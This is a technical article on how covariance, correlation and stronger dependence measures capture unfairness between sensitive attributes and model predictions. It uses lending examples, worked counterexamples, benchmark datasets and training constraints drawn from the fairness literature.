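# Covariance, correlation and stronger measures of dependence between sensitive attributes and model predictions

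## Background: fairness as statistical independence

Group fairness criteria are statistical conditions on the output of a predictive model. Each one requires some rate or distribution to be the same across groups of people, such as women and men or applicants of different races. The simplest criterion requires the output to be statistically independent of the group, so that knowing a person's group gives no information about the output they receive. Full independence is difficult to check and enforce, so many methods instead use zero covariance, a weaker condition that can be checked by computing a single average. How much weaker it is depends on whether the output is a number or a yes/no decision, and on how many groups there are.

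### A lending model

Lending is a standard example. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) lists the usual inputs of a lending model, including credit history, income, employment status, and the size and purpose of the loan. The model uses these to predict the risk that an applicant will default. Suppose its output is a score R between 0 and 1 that is higher when repayment is more likely. The bank approves everyone whose score exceeds a threshold t. The decision Ŷ is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The true label Y is 1 if the applicant would repay. The sensitive attribute S is the personal characteristic on which predictions should not depend. For now, it takes two values, 0 and 1, for two groups of applicants.

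The bank cannot ensure fairness by hiding S from the model. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) rejects this "fairness through unawareness" because other features carry the same information. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives an example: in the United States, visits to the website Pinterest had a small correlation with being female. One such feature predicts sex poorly, but a browsing history contains many of them, and together they predict it much better. Group fairness criteria therefore apply to the model's outputs, regardless of which inputs it used.

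### Independence and the parity gap

The score is independent of the sensitive attribute if its whole distribution is the same in both groups:

P(R ≤ r | S = 0) = P(R ≤ r | S = 1) for every value r.

Independence requires that, for every threshold, the same share of each group scores below it. Equal average scores do not guarantee this.

Demographic parity is the same requirement placed on the decision. Since a decision has only two values, one equation covers it:

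P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1).

In words, the bank approves the same share of each group. The parity gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' approval rates. A bank that approves 62% of one group and 50% of the other has a parity gap of 0.12. With more than two groups, there is a gap for every pair. One way to summarize these gaps is to take the largest, as *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) does.

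US employment practice uses a ratio instead. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) describe the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb associated with 1978 federal guidelines, under which an employer may be liable for discrimination if one group's hiring rate is less than 80% of another's. They interpret the rule as demographic parity with some leeway and cite evidence that vendors of hiring software treat it as a hard constraint. The bank above would just pass, with a ratio of 50/62, or about 81%.

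"Statistical parity", "group fairness" and "equal acceptance rate" can all mean demographic parity, and some authors apply "demographic parity" to scores as well as decisions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for instance, defines it as independence between the model's estimated probability and S. This is a much stronger condition than parity of decisions. If the score is independent of S, decisions made with any common threshold satisfy demographic parity, but parity at one threshold does not imply that the score is independent of S. For example, a lender whose scores depend on the group might approve 60% of both groups at a threshold of 0.5, but 30% of one and 10% of the other at 0.7.

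### Equalized odds and the case against parity

Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to treating a parity gap of zero as fair, both of which they credit to earlier work by Dwork and colleagues. First, a bank can reach parity by choosing creditworthy applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. This can happen without malice if the bank has little data on one group. Second, parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates.

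Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 800 in the first and 600 in the second would repay. With perfect foresight, the lender approves exactly those people, and the parity gap is 0.2. The lender could close the gap by approving 700 from each group, refusing 100 people in the first who would have repaid and lending to 100 in the second who will default. The error rate is then 0.1 in each group. Under parity, the two error rates must sum to at least the difference between the groups' repayment rates, which is 0.2 here, so no other scheme that satisfies parity has a lower sum. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) takes this bound from earlier work.

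Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds instead, which asks for independence of decision and sensitive attribute among people with the same true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1.

Equalized odds requires that applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group, and that the same holds for applicants who would default. A perfect predictor satisfies this condition. Equalized odds is demographic parity applied separately to repayers and defaulters, so anyone who prefers it to demographic parity still has to measure dependence, and can use the same tools within each label.

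The two criteria conflict. Suppose the bank meets equalized odds by approving a share u of repayers and a share v of defaulters in both groups. If a fraction π₀ of one group and π₁ of the other would repay, the approval rates are π₀u + (1 − π₀)v and π₁u + (1 − π₁)v, and the parity gap is |π₀ − π₁| × |u − v|. The gap is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate or the bank approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate.

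How much harm this does in practice varies. *Classification* analyzes Federal Reserve data from 2003 on about 174,000 people with credit scores. When thresholds equalized acceptance rates, the false positive rate (the approval rate among people who later fell seriously behind on payments) was more than three times as high for Black applicants as for Asian applicants. Parikh and colleagues trained models whose internal representation of each person was nearly independent of the sensitive attribute, which makes the score and the decision nearly independent of it too. On Dutch census data, the parity gap fell from 0.30 to 0.01, but the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31. AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, dropped from 0.90 to 0.71. These conditions were harsh because the researchers had deleted half the positive examples from the group with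 fewer of them, and because demographic parity alone does not require an independent representation. On data about criminal defendants and on two chest X-ray tasks, the same treatment narrowed the equalized-odds gap.

Whether parity is the right goal is a moral question that can't be settled by measuring dependence. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) consider parity well suited to cases where the past decisions used as training labels were biased, but think it may be misleading where the labels are sound. Hertweck and colleagues find counterexamples to the natural moral rule that independence is required exactly when groups differ in their measured qualifications because of injustice or measurement error.

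### Covariance and correlation

Covariance is the average product of two variables' deviations from their means:

Cov(S, R) = E[(S − E[S]) (R − E[R])],

where E stands for the average over the population. It is positive if people with a high value of S tend to have high scores, negative if they tend to have low ones, and zero if there is no such tendency in either direction. Its size depends on the units. A bank that rescales its scores from 0–1 to 0–100 multiplies the covariance by 100 without changing anything for its applicants. Correlation removes the units by dividing by the two standard deviations:

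Corr(S, R) = Cov(S, R) / (σ_S σ_R).

The result lies between −1 and 1, and reaches those extremes only when one variable is an exact straight-line function of the other.

Both quantities require S to be a number. Coding two groups as 0 and 1 is harmless, but coding four racial groups as 1, 2, 3 and 4 makes the covariance depend on an arbitrary order and spacing. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* addresses this by using a separate 0/1 variable for each pair of groups.

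Independence implies zero covariance, because Cov(S, R) = E[SR] − E[S]E[R] and, for independent variables, the average of the product equals the product of the averages. The converse fails in general, since two groups' scores can have the same average but different distributions. It does hold in the practically important case of a yes/no decision and two groups, where zero covariance is equivalent to demographic parity.

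Covariance is attractive mostly because it is easy to compute. On a sample of N people, it is one average, (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − s̄) rᵢ, where s̄ is the sample mean of S, and it doesn't require estimating a distribution.

Covariance is especially useful in training. Zafar and colleagues wanted classifiers that satisfy the four-fifths rule, but found the rule very hard to build into the training problem. Approval rates change only when someone crosses the decision threshold. A slight change to the model's weights often moves no one across, so the result does not show which direction to adjust them. The rule is also non-convex in the weights, so a search can stall far from the best solution. They instead used the decision-boundary covariance, which replaces the yes/no decision with the signed distance to the classifier's decision boundary. For the linear classifiers they studied, this covariance is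 a convex function of the weights, and adding it as a constraint does not make training more complex.

### The claim for stronger measures

Zhong and Tandon (2023), in *Learning Fair Classifiers via Min-Max F-divergence Regularization*, argue that covariance and correlation are too weak a substitute for independence, because a small correlation does not guarantee it. They add to the training loss a penalty based on an f-divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions using a convex function of their ratio. Here the two distributions are those of the classifier's outputs for two groups. They conclude that, compared with covariance and correlation, f-divergences are "stronger notions to capture dependence" and "provide stronger fairness guarantees". They also report a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than competing methods.

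It pays to take this apart, because the pieces can be true or false separately.

A measure detects all dependence if it is zero only when the output is independent of the sensitive attribute S. Whether a measure has this property can be determined mathematically, without experiments, and depends on the type of output. For a yes/no decision about two groups, zero covariance implies independence, but a score can have zero covariance with S and still depend strongly on it.

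Trained models seldom bring a dependence measure to exactly zero, so a proof that zero means independence is not enough in practice. A small value might still be compatible with a large parity gap. A bank that measures 0.01, for example, needs to know whether the gap could still be 0.1, either at its current threshold or at another. To find out, it needs an inequality that bounds the gap in terms of the measure.

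**Does training with it give better models?** A better model is more accurate at the same parity gap, or has a smaller gap at the same accuracy. Only experiments can show this, because a measure with good theoretical properties may not work well in training. The training program has to estimate the measure from batches of a few hundred or a few thousand people, so a crude penalty that is easy to estimate could give better models than a refined one that is hard to estimate.

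Zhong and Tandon define demographic parity for a yes/no classifier, and their main experiments use two groups. Zero covariance between decision and group is equivalent to parity only in this setting, where both variables are binary. If an f-divergence penalty does better there, the reason must be how the penalties act on the scores during training, or how well each one can be estimated and optimized, because the covariance between decisions and groups already captures any dependence between them.

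### Four benchmark datasets

Their evidence comes from one synthetic dataset and four real ones that recur throughout this literature:

- **Adult** holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US Current Population Survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, usually with sex or race as the sensitive attribute.
- **COMPAS** covers criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial risk tool of that name scored in 2013 and 2014; the task is to predict reoffending within two years, and the sensitive attribute is usually race.
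- **Law School** comes from a 1991 survey across 163 US law schools and asks for a prediction of who will pass the bar exam, most often with race as the sensitive attribute.
- **CelebA** contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes/no labels each, of which fairness researchers commonly predict "attractive" and treat gender as sensitive.

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 fairness articles published between 2014 and mid-2021. The Adult dataset appeared in 118 of them, COMPAS in 81, Law School in 17 and CelebA in 16. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) still names COMPAS and Adult among the three usual test datasets.

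Datasets with the same name can differ between papers. Law School has 20,798 records in *Reranking individuals* (2024) and 4,862 in Zhong and Tandon's version, so results from different papers may not be comparable. The labels have more serious problems. Fabris and colleagues note that accuracy and fairness on Adult are very sensitive to the arbitrary $50,000 cut-off, and that the COMPAS labels are meant to capture reoffending but record rearrest, which depends on where and whom the police patrol. These problems matter less for comparing measures of dependence than for making claims about courts or wages, since every method faces the same faulty labels. But a ranking of methods on these four datasets could easily change on another dataset.

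## What a covariance of zero establishes and what it misses

For a yes/no decision and two groups, the covariance is the difference in approval rates multiplied by a number that depends only on the group sizes, so zero covariance means the decision is independent of group. When the score or the attribute has more than two values, the covariance can be zero even though the two are dependent. Any measure, strong or weak, can miss dependence on a combination of attributes if it checks each attribute separately, because a decision can be independent of sex and of race and still depend on the two together.

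### Where zero covariance is independence

Let p be the share of applicants with S = 1, and let a₁ and a₀ be the approval rates of the two groups. The product ŶS equals 1 only for approved members of group 1, so its average is pa₁. The overall approval rate is pa₁ + (1 − p)a₀. Putting both into Cov(Ŷ, S) = E[ŶS] − E[Ŷ]E[S] gives

Cov(Ŷ, S) = pa₁ − p[pa₁ + (1 − p)a₀] = p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₀).

The absolute value of the last factor is the parity gap. As long as both groups have members, p(1 − p) is positive, so the covariance is zero exactly when the approval rates are equal, which is demographic parity. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity to describe how strongly two yes/no labels on medical images are associated.

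If the output is a score, the same algebra gives Cov(R, S) = p(1 − p)(E[R | S = 1] − E[R | S = 0]). Zero covariance means only that the two groups have the same average score.

For several groups, an analyst can define one indicator variable per group: Sⱼ is 1 for members of group j and 0 for everyone else. If group j makes up a share pⱼ of the applicants and has approval rate aⱼ, then

Cov(Ŷ, Sⱼ) = pⱼ(aⱼ − a),

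where a is the overall approval rate. These covariances are all zero exactly when every group has the overall approval rate. *LEACE* (2023), a paper by Belrose and colleagues on removing information about a concept from a model's internal data, proves the version for numerical outputs, in which all the covariances are zero exactly when every group has the same mean.

The outcome can also have several values, such as approve, refuse and refer to a loan officer, in which case the analyst needs an indicator for each one. The covariance between the indicator of outcome k and the indicator of group j is P(Ŷ = k, S = j) − P(Ŷ = k)P(S = j). If every entry in this table of covariances is zero, every joint probability is the product of the separate probabilities, which is the definition of independence. So for variables with finitely many values, covariance is a complete test of independence, provided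 that the analyst computes the whole table and doesn't replace it with a single number, which loses information.

Zero covariance also implies independence when S and R are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of the two follows a normal distribution. The covariance controls the only term in their joint density that links the two variables, so when it is zero, the density is a function of S times a function of R. It isn't enough for each variable to be normal by itself. If S is normal with mean zero and a fair coin toss sets R to S or −S, then R is also normal and has zero covariance with S, but the two are dependent because they always have the same absolute value. Few fairness problems come near the jointly Gaussian case, since sex and race are categories and most scores lie between 0 and 1.

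### The same gap can give very different covariances

The factor p(1 − p) makes a covariance hard to interpret. A parity gap of 0.2 gives a covariance of 0.05 if the groups are equal in size, but only 0.0095 if one group makes up 5% of the applicants.

| Share of group S = 1 | p(1 − p) | Covariance at a gap of 0.2 | Largest gap if covariance may not exceed 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
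| 20% | 0.16 | 0.032 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0095 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.002 | 1 (no limit) |

The last column matters when setting a limit on covariance, because the same limit of 0.01 is strict for two equal groups and lax for a minority of 5%. The limit has no effect for a minority of 1%, since a bank could refuse that whole group, approve everyone else and still comply.

Of the 19,237 chest X-rays that He and colleagues studied, 1,423 show a chest tube. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, a gap of 0.77. Because so few images show a tube, the covariance between the two labels is only about 0.053. With two groups of equal size, a gap of 0.21 would give the same covariance.

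Correlation reduces the problem but does not remove it. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

Corr(Ŷ, S) = (a₁ − a₀) √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))],

where q is the overall approval rate. If p and q are both one half, the correlation is simply the difference in approval rates. *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (2025), which uses the correlation between a yes/no protected attribute and a risk value as a fairness measure, has a small example of this kind. One of three people in the protected group and two of three outside it have the high risk value, and the correlation is −1/3. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, though, a gap of 0.2 gives a correlation of just 0.087. The simplest remedy is to divide the covariance by p(1 − p), which returns the difference in approval rates.

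Some researchers deliberately give small groups little weight. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, multiply each group's share of the population by the distance between its approval rate and the overall rate, and require the product to stay below a tolerance. By the identity for indicators, this product is the absolute covariance between the decision and membership in the group. They weight groups by size because nobody can estimate a tiny group's approval rate well. This makes sense for an auditor who checks thousands of groups, but it is a poor reason for a bank to do the same with a single minority of 5%. Among 10,000 applicants, that minority has 500 members, enough to estimate its approval rate to within about 4 percentage points.

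A formula can also look like a covariance without being one. Wang, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*, compare covariance with a common relaxation of the parity gap, |E[R·1(S = 1)] − E[R·1(S = 0)]|, where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The relaxation weights each person's score by +1 or −1 depending on the group, while the covariance uses weights of 1 − p and −p. Wang and colleagues state that a training example's influence through the covariance is half its influence through the relaxation whenever there are two groups, but this holds only if the groups are equal in size. In their experiment on the Adult data, they resampled the records to balance the groups. With unequal groups, the relaxation can indicate unfairness where there is none. For example, a model that gives everyone a score of 1 has zero covariance with S,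 but at p = 0.05 the relaxation equals 0.9.

### Example A: equal average scores, unequal approval rates

Take two groups of equal size whose scores have these distributions:

| Score | Share of group A | Share of group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1/3 |

The average score is 0.5 in both groups, so the covariance between group and score is zero. A bank with a threshold of 0.5 approves 67% of group A and 33% of group B. Group B's approval rate is half of group A's, far below the 80% that the four-fifths rule calls for. If the bank raises its threshold to 0.7, it approves nobody in group A and 33% of group B. The gap is the same size but now favors group B.

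The parity gap can be much larger than this. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.5, while in group B one person in 51 scores 1 and the rest score 0.49. The averages are again equal. At a threshold of 0.495 the bank approves all of group A and about 2% of group B, a gap of 0.98. Moving group B's common score closer to 0.5, while keeping the averages equal, can bring the gap arbitrarily close to 1. A covariance of zero between scores and groups therefore puts no useful limit on the parity gap of the decisions.

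Whether these scores count as fair depends on the definition of parity. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes equal approval rates at a given threshold, equal average scores and equal score distributions. The scores in the table have equal averages but fail the other two conditions. They still satisfy "statistical parity" as defined in *LEACE*, which requires only equal average outputs.

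An analyst using only covariance can still detect the dependence by transforming the scores first. Thresholding them at 0.5 gives a decision whose covariance with group membership is 0.25 × 1/3, or 0.083, in absolute value. Repeating this at every threshold tests full independence. Squaring the scores also works here, because the average squared score is 0.27 in group A and 0.33 in group B, which gives a covariance of 0.015 with membership of group B. Maximal correlation, one of the stronger measures, is the highest correlation achievable over all such transformations of both variables.

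Scores that are independent of the group satisfy parity at every threshold. A small but nonzero f-divergence between the groups' score distributions gives similar protection because, by the data-processing inequality, no processing of the score can increase the divergence.

### Example B: an attribute with three values

A yes/no decision is not enough to rescue covariance if the sensitive attribute has more than two values. Suppose a lender has three equal age bands, young, middle and old, and an analyst codes them as −1, 0 and 1. The lender gives a score of 1 to everyone young or old and a score of 0 to everyone in the middle, then approves those with a score of 1. The average of S is zero, so the covariance is the average of the product:

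Cov(S, R) = (1/3)(−1)(1) + (1/3)(0)(0) + (1/3)(1)(1) = 0.

Age determines the decision completely, and the parity gap between the middle band and either of the others is 1. The covariance is zero because approvals of young people lower it by exactly as much as approvals of old people raise it.

The exact zero depends on the coding. If the analyst uses typical ages of 25, 45 and 75 instead, the correlation is 0.11. A reader could dismiss that as a weak trend, even though an applicant's age predicts the decision without error. Using one indicator per band shows the dependence much more clearly. The overall approval rate is 2/3, so the covariances are 1/9 for the young, −2/9 for the middle band and 1/9 for the old.

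Continuous variables can also be dependent when their correlation is close to zero. *Learning Conditional Expectation Operators via Functional Newton Updates* (2026) includes a test in which one variable is the square of another plus random noise, so the points form a U. The sample correlation was −0.019, but a permutation test, which compares the observed dependence with the dependence after randomly reshuffling one of the variables, detected dependence with a p-value of 0.001.

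How much this matters depends on the attribute. It is a real concern for age, because a model could quite plausibly treat people in mid-career differently from both younger and older people. Exact age in years also has no natural set of indicators, so the analyst has to choose age bands, and the result can depend on where they begin and end. Distance covariance and maximal correlation do not require bands.

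### Example C: two attributes at once

Now let the output be a yes/no decision, and let sex and race each have two values. The four combinations are equally common, and the approval rates are:

| | Race 1 | Race 2 | Both races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Women | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Both sexes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Men and women have the same approval rate, and so do the two races, so both covariances are zero. The two-by-two identity then implies that the decision is independent of sex and of race, considered separately. Yet the approval rate is 0.3 for women of race 1 and 0.7 for women of race 2.

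Even a stronger measure, applied to each attribute separately, cannot detect that predictions depend on sex and race jointly if they depend on neither alone. Mutual information, an f-divergence or any other sound measure of dependence must be zero for each attribute, because the predictions are independent of each one. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) shows this with distance covariance, using a variable that depends on two others in this way. Its distance covariance was close to zero with each of the two but clearly above zero with the pair.

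The choice of attribute matters more here than the choice of measure, because even plain covariance detects the dependence when the analyst uses an indicator for the combination of sex and race. For men of race 1, the covariance between that indicator and the decision is 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.05.

The example is a milder version of one by Kearns and colleagues, in which a classifier approves only black men and white women. They call this pattern fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favor a party. They report similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes later experiments in which common fairness methods often satisfied parity for each attribute but left substantial gaps between combinations of attributes.

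The true label can serve as the second attribute. In an example from He and colleagues, an output is 1 when exactly one of two independent coin flips comes up heads. If the two flips represent repayment and group membership in lending, the bank approves the defaulters of one group and the repayers of the other. Its decision is independent of the group, so the parity gap is zero. But among people with the same true label, the group determines the decision, which is the worst possible violation of equalized odds.

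Checking every combination soon becomes difficult, because d yes/no attributes have 2ᵈ combinations, and an auditor may also care about broader groups such as all women over 40. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated group within a rich family of groups is essentially as hard as a standard learning problem, predicting the decision from the sensitive attributes alone. The two are linked because a group with an unusual approval rate is a pattern that helps to predict decisions. The learning problem is intractable in the worst case, even for simple families of groups, but ordinary learning algorithms often do well on it in practice. An auditor can therefore train one to predict the decisions and examine the groups it picks out. If this search finds no badly treated group, that is weaker evidence that none exists than a complete check would give, because the algorithm may have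 missed one.

### What zero covariance does guarantee

*LEACE* proves that, for categorical groups with one indicator each, a score has zero covariance with group membership if and only if no linear predictor can recover the group from the score better than a constant guess can. "Better" here means a lower average loss under any convex loss function, including squared error and the logistic loss common in classifier training.

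To prove one direction, suppose that all groups have the same average output. Any linear predictor of group membership then has the same average prediction for every group, because it is linear. Under a convex loss, its average loss within each group is at least the loss of that average prediction, so a constant predictor that always gives the average prediction does at least as well. For the other direction, suppose the groups' averages differ. Then a small change in the weights of the best constant predictor, toward the group with the higher average, reduces its logistic loss.

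The restriction to convex losses matters because counting mistakes is not a convex loss. In example A, the rule "guess group A if the score is above 0.5" is right for two thirds of people, while a constant guess is right for half. A score of 0.6 occurs only in group A and a score of 0.9 only in group B, so a nonlinear rule that guesses A at 0.6 and B at 0.3 or 0.9 is right for five sixths.

*LEACE* extends the guarantee to numerical attributes such as age, but only for squared error. In example B, the score does not help estimate the numerical code of someone's age band, because the average code is 0 among both the approved and the refused. The score still reveals exactly who belongs to the middle band.

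He and colleagues measured how much information about an attribute can remain after every covariance with it is brought to zero. They worked with embeddings, lists of 768 numbers that a neural network produces to summarize an image, and used the method from *LEACE*, which brings the covariances to zero while changing the embeddings as little as possible. Their tests on CelebA covered 85 pairs of attributes and four networks. On the data used for the adjustment, a linear predictor of the erased attribute had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is chance. On new images, linear predictors reached 0.538 to 0.554, because a covariance of zero in one sample need not be zero in the next. Small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903 on new images. A single credit score can hold much less hidden information than 768 numbers, so these figures should not be read as typical of scores, but they show that an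 output can pass a linear test even when a small nonlinear model can recover the attribute well from it.

The guarantee still has some value for fairness. In an experiment on short biographies, *LEACE* removed the covariance between gender and a language model's embeddings, then measured how well a classifier recognized people's professions. The gap between women and men in the rate of correct recognition fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But retraining the classifier on the adjusted embeddings raised the gap to 0.158, even though the embeddings still had zero covariance with gender.

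Part of such a gap is unavoidable, because demographic parity and equalized odds also conflict when applied to average scores. He et al. prove that if the label and the attribute are associated, a linear score whose average differs between the two labels cannot have zero covariance with the attribute both overall and within each label.

### A covariance that equals the fairness gap

If the indicators are well chosen, covariance can match a fairness gap exactly even with many outcomes and many combinations of attributes. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering*, use this to build a method called COVA-FC. Clustering sorts people into K sets of similar individuals, and fair clustering asks that the assignment to sets be independent of the sensitive attributes. Lee and colleagues treat each combination of attributes as a subgroup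 s and define the gap as

Δ = maxₛ πₛ Σₖ |pₖ − pₖ|ₛ|,

where πₛ is the subgroup's share of the population, pₖ is the share of all people in cluster k and pₖ|ₛ is the share of the subgroup in that cluster.

This gap can be expressed through covariances in two steps. First, by the identity for several groups, the covariance between the indicator of cluster k and the indicator of subgroup s is πₛ(pₖ|ₛ − pₖ). Second, each cluster is assigned a number βₖ between −1 and 1. The covariance between membership in subgroup s and the βₖ of a person's cluster is the sum of the covariances from the first step, each multiplied by its βₖ. This sum is largest when βₖ is 1 for every positive covariance and −1 for every negative one, and it then equals the sum of their absolute values. The largest such value over all subgroups is exactly Δ.

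Taking the maximum over the numbers βₖ prevents the cancellation in example B, where an arbitrary coding let two departures from parity offset each other. The subgroup indicators address example C. For each subgroup, the sum in the formula is twice the total variation between the subgroup's distribution over clusters and the overall one, and total variation is an f-divergence. Maximizing covariance over enough functions therefore gives one of the stronger measures.

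Lee and colleagues wanted the covariance form for its speed. In the original formula, moving one person to another cluster changes the shares that enter every term. With the βₖ and the subgroup fixed, the covariance is a sum with one term per person, so a computer can update everyone in parallel. On a Dutch census dataset, COVA-FC took 30 seconds, against 48 to 292 for five other methods. On the Adult data, it reduced the gap to 0.0002, while the method closest to it in speed reached 0.0158 at best. COVA-FC also had a slightly lower clustering cost there (0.47 against 0.50, where lower is better). On a dataset of US communities with 18 attributes, it again reached a smaller gap (0.0056 against 0.0171), but its clustering cost was much higher (0.86 against 0.58).

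An exact match with the gap Δ is only as useful as Δ itself, which multiplies each subgroup's disparity by its share of the population. This weighting keeps a subgroup with one member from dominating the result, but it can also hide a large disparity, as an example from Lee and colleagues shows. In it, 256 people have eight yes/no attributes, with one person for each combination, and the first attribute determines which of two clusters each person is in. Δ is only 1/256 because each subgroup has so little weight, while the gap for the first attribute alone is 1/2. Lee and colleagues' remedy is to include the broad groups in the maximum along with the narrow ones. Very small subgroups also occur in real data. The 1,994 records in the communities data fall into 1,180 different combinations, an average of fewer than two records each.

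### Reading a reported covariance or correlation

- Find out whether the figure concerns decisions or scores. Only for decisions does it determine the parity gap, and only at the threshold that produced them. A signed distance to a decision boundary counts as a score.
- For decisions and two groups, convert the figure to a gap. Divide a covariance by p(1 − p), or multiply a correlation by √[q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p))]. A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible, but with a minority of 5% and an overall approval rate of 50% it means a gap of 0.11.
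- For scores, ask for each group's approval rate at the current threshold and at any others the organization might adopt.
- If the attribute has more than two values, check for one indicator per group. A single numerical code can hide a difference between the middle and the extremes.
- If there are several attributes, look for results on their combinations, with the number of people in each. A near-zero covariance for a very small group means little.
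- Check that the figure comes from people whose data played no part in training the model. Training can push the covariance to zero on its own sample and leave some on everyone else.

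## Using covariance as a constraint in training

The decision-boundary covariance of Zafar and colleagues is easy to constrain in training, but holding it at zero does not guarantee demographic parity. It measures people's distance from the boundary, while parity depends only on which side they are on. It also captures only linear dependence, so with two groups, zero covariance means only that their average distances are equal.

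### From the parity gap to a solvable constraint

A linear classifier computes dᵢ = θ·xᵢ + b for person i, where xᵢ is the list of the person's features, θ is a list of weights and b is the intercept. It approves the person if dᵢ is positive. The decision boundary is where d equals zero, and dᵢ is proportional to the person's signed distance from it.

By the two-by-two identity, the difference in approval rates is the covariance between decision and group, divided by p(1 − p):

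a₁ − a₀ = 1/[p(1 − p)] × (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − s̄) 1(dᵢ > 0).

This difference is hard to hold at zero in training because the yes/no step 1(dᵢ > 0) makes the constraint non-convex. In *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines*, Olfat and Aswani (2017) tried to handle the step exactly, with a yes/no variable for each person at each threshold, but found this too slow for all but very small datasets. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) prove, under an assumption from complexity theory, that it takes exponential time in the worst case to find a classifier with a loss within 1/8 of the best fair linear classifier's and an equalized-odds gap below 1/8.

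Zafar and colleagues replace the yes/no step with dᵢ itself and drop the constant in front:

minimize the training loss L(θ), subject to −c ≤ (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − s̄) dᵢ ≤ c.

The sum is the decision-boundary covariance, and c is a limit that the user chooses. The constraint is linear in the weights because dᵢ is. If the loss is also convex, a standard solver can find the weights with the lowest loss that satisfy the constraint, and no other weights have both a lower loss and a lower covariance. The method also works for support vector machines with a kernel, which classify people by their similarity to training examples and can have curved boundaries.

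With c = 0, the constraint is a single equation, θ·(x̄₁ − x̄₀) = 0, where x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the two groups' average features. It makes the average distance the same in both groups. For an attribute with several values, the user adds one constraint per group indicator. Zafar and colleagues suggest also adding one for every combination of attributes to prevent fairness gerrymandering.

A positive c is hard to interpret because the covariance depends on group sizes and on the scale of the weights. Dividing θ and b by ten divides the covariance by ten without changing any decision. The training loss discourages small weights to some extent, but a classifier can still partly meet the constraint by shrinking its weights.

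Users who can't say what c should be can instead minimize the absolute covariance while keeping the loss within a factor 1 + γ of its unconstrained minimum. Zafar and colleagues also propose this version, with the "business necessity" clause of US discrimination doctrine in mind. Under that clause, an employer should cause the least disparity compatible with a required level of performance.

### Versions for error rates

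To equalize error rates, Zafar and colleagues replace dᵢ with min(0, yᵢdᵢ), where yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the true label. This is zero for everyone the classifier labels correctly, and minus the distance from the boundary for everyone else. For false positives, they compute the covariance only among people whose true label is negative. An earlier version averaged over everyone, which does not fully remove the disparity if the groups have different shares of negative labels. These constraints are no longer convex. A solver can handle them by splitting them into a convex and a concave part, but it is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

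Woodworth and colleagues propose a condition that remains linear in the weights. They call it equalized correlations:

Cov(R, S) Var(Y) = Cov(R, Y) Cov(Y, S).

The score may covary with the sensitive attribute, but it must have zero covariance with the part of the attribute that a linear function of the true label cannot predict. If the features, the attribute and the label are jointly Gaussian, a linear score satisfies this condition exactly when it satisfies equalized odds. This equivalence does not cover yes/no labels or groups, which are never Gaussian, and in general the condition is weaker than equalized odds. For squared loss, the best linear score under the condition can be computed without retraining from the best unconstrained linear score, the attribute and their covariances with the label.

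Donini and colleagues (2018) use a linear relaxation of the requirement that true positive rates be equal. In the lending example, the relaxed constraint requires applicants who would repay to have the same average distance from the decision boundary in both groups. This constraint has the same form as Zafar and colleagues' constraint, so it has the same weaknesses.

### Reported results

Zafar and colleagues first used artificial data in which they could vary how closely group and label were related. A logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, had an accuracy of 0.87 and gave a positive decision to 33% of one group and 74% of the other. Their tightest constraint brought the rates to 50% and 51% and lowered accuracy to 0.74. When group and label were more closely related, making the rates nearly equal lowered accuracy further, from 0.87 to 0.60. A more flexible classifier, a support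 vector machine with a curved boundary, still had a gap of 0.08 in the harder of its two settings, even with c = 0.

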